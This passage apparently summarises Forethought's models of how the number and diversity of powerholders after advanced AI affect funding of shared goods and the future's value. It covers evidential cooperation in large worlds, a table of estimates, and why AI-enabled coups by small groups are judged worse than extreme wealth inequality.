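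People may also spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goods, whatever these cost. Forethought thinks this fits how people behave now, since they rarely give much more when they learn that charities are more effective than they had thought. Nash's solution can produce the same behaviour within one person. If her selfish and altruistic sides both have square-root utility in what they spend and bargain as equals, each always gets half of her budget. With fixed fractions, neither dispersal nor coordination would change how much goes to shared goods. One commenter on Christiano's essay argues that people who truly wanted to end extreme poverty would try harder to coordinate, and thinks people give mainly to look good, if only to themselves.

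Even a dictator might fund shared goods if she accepted evidential cooperation in large worlds, the view that her own choice is evidence about what similar agents choose elsewhere in a vast universe, including in places she can never affect. If she funds something they all value, she should expect them to fund it too, and she benefits from all of it, whereas funding simulations of herself suggests that they will simulate themselves, which is worthless to her. She would have no reason to free-ride and no need for other powerholders on Earth. But she would have to accept a disputed theory of decision-making and believe that enough similar agents exist.

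### Coups and inequality

Forethought's estimates agree that most of the gains come before power is anywhere near equal.

| Effect of adding powerholders | Point at which it stops helping |
|---|---|
| Someone to challenge a ruler's views | 10–100 |
| Insights from rare moral views | About 10,000 |
| A better chance of including bodhisattvas, if destroyers are possible | About 10,000 |
| A better chance of including bodhisattvas, if they aren't | About 1 million |
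| Enough people to fund shared goods | About 1 million |

The last figure assumes that people value shared goods somewhere from a millionth as much as private goods to just as much, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Ten people would then have a one-in-six chance of finding a shared good worth funding, 1,000 people would have an even chance, and a million would be almost certain to find one. Forethought was less confident in an earlier paper that a million is enough. It considered it somewhat plausible that people would value private goods a few billion times as much as shared ones, and funding the shared ones would then take billions of powerholders.

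Forethought puts the best number of powerholders at between 10,000 and a million on these models alone, and probably higher once fairness, legitimacy and the selection of bad rulers are considered. It warns that the figures are very sensitive to guesses about rates that nobody can measure. They also assume that powerholders differ as much as people chosen at random, which is particularly doubtful for a small group that seizes power together. Even a large elite might have less varied values than its size suggests. If bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000, a million owners of capital would achieve 50% of the future's possible value, but only 9% if they belonged to 1,000 groups, each with uniform values.

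At those rates, and without destroyers, ten people who seized all power would achieve 0.1% of the possible value on average. A million powerholders would achieve 50%, the same as the whole world population. Forethought concludes that preventing AI-enabled coups by small groups is more important than preventing wider kinds of concentration, such as rising wealth inequality.

In the trading model, even extreme inequality can be much less harmful than a coup. Suppose ten people own 99% of everything and a million others share the remaining 1%. The ten are almost certainly all easygoers, so they will sell distant galaxies cheaply to the bodhisattvas and rivals among the million, and the future still achieves about half of its possible value. If the ten had seized everything in a coup, the others would have nothing to offer in exchange for the galaxies.

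But the ten would seriously hinder funding for shared goods. Each owns almost a tenth of all resources, so even if everyone else gave everything, she would get only about ten times as much of the shared good as she could buy alone. If she valued it a thousandth as much as her private projects, she would refuse any deal, and only the million's 1% would go to it. The million could outvote the ten and tax them if the government still answered to voters. If the ten also controlled the government, they could block the tax and forbid the sale of galaxies, leaving the million little better off than after a coup.
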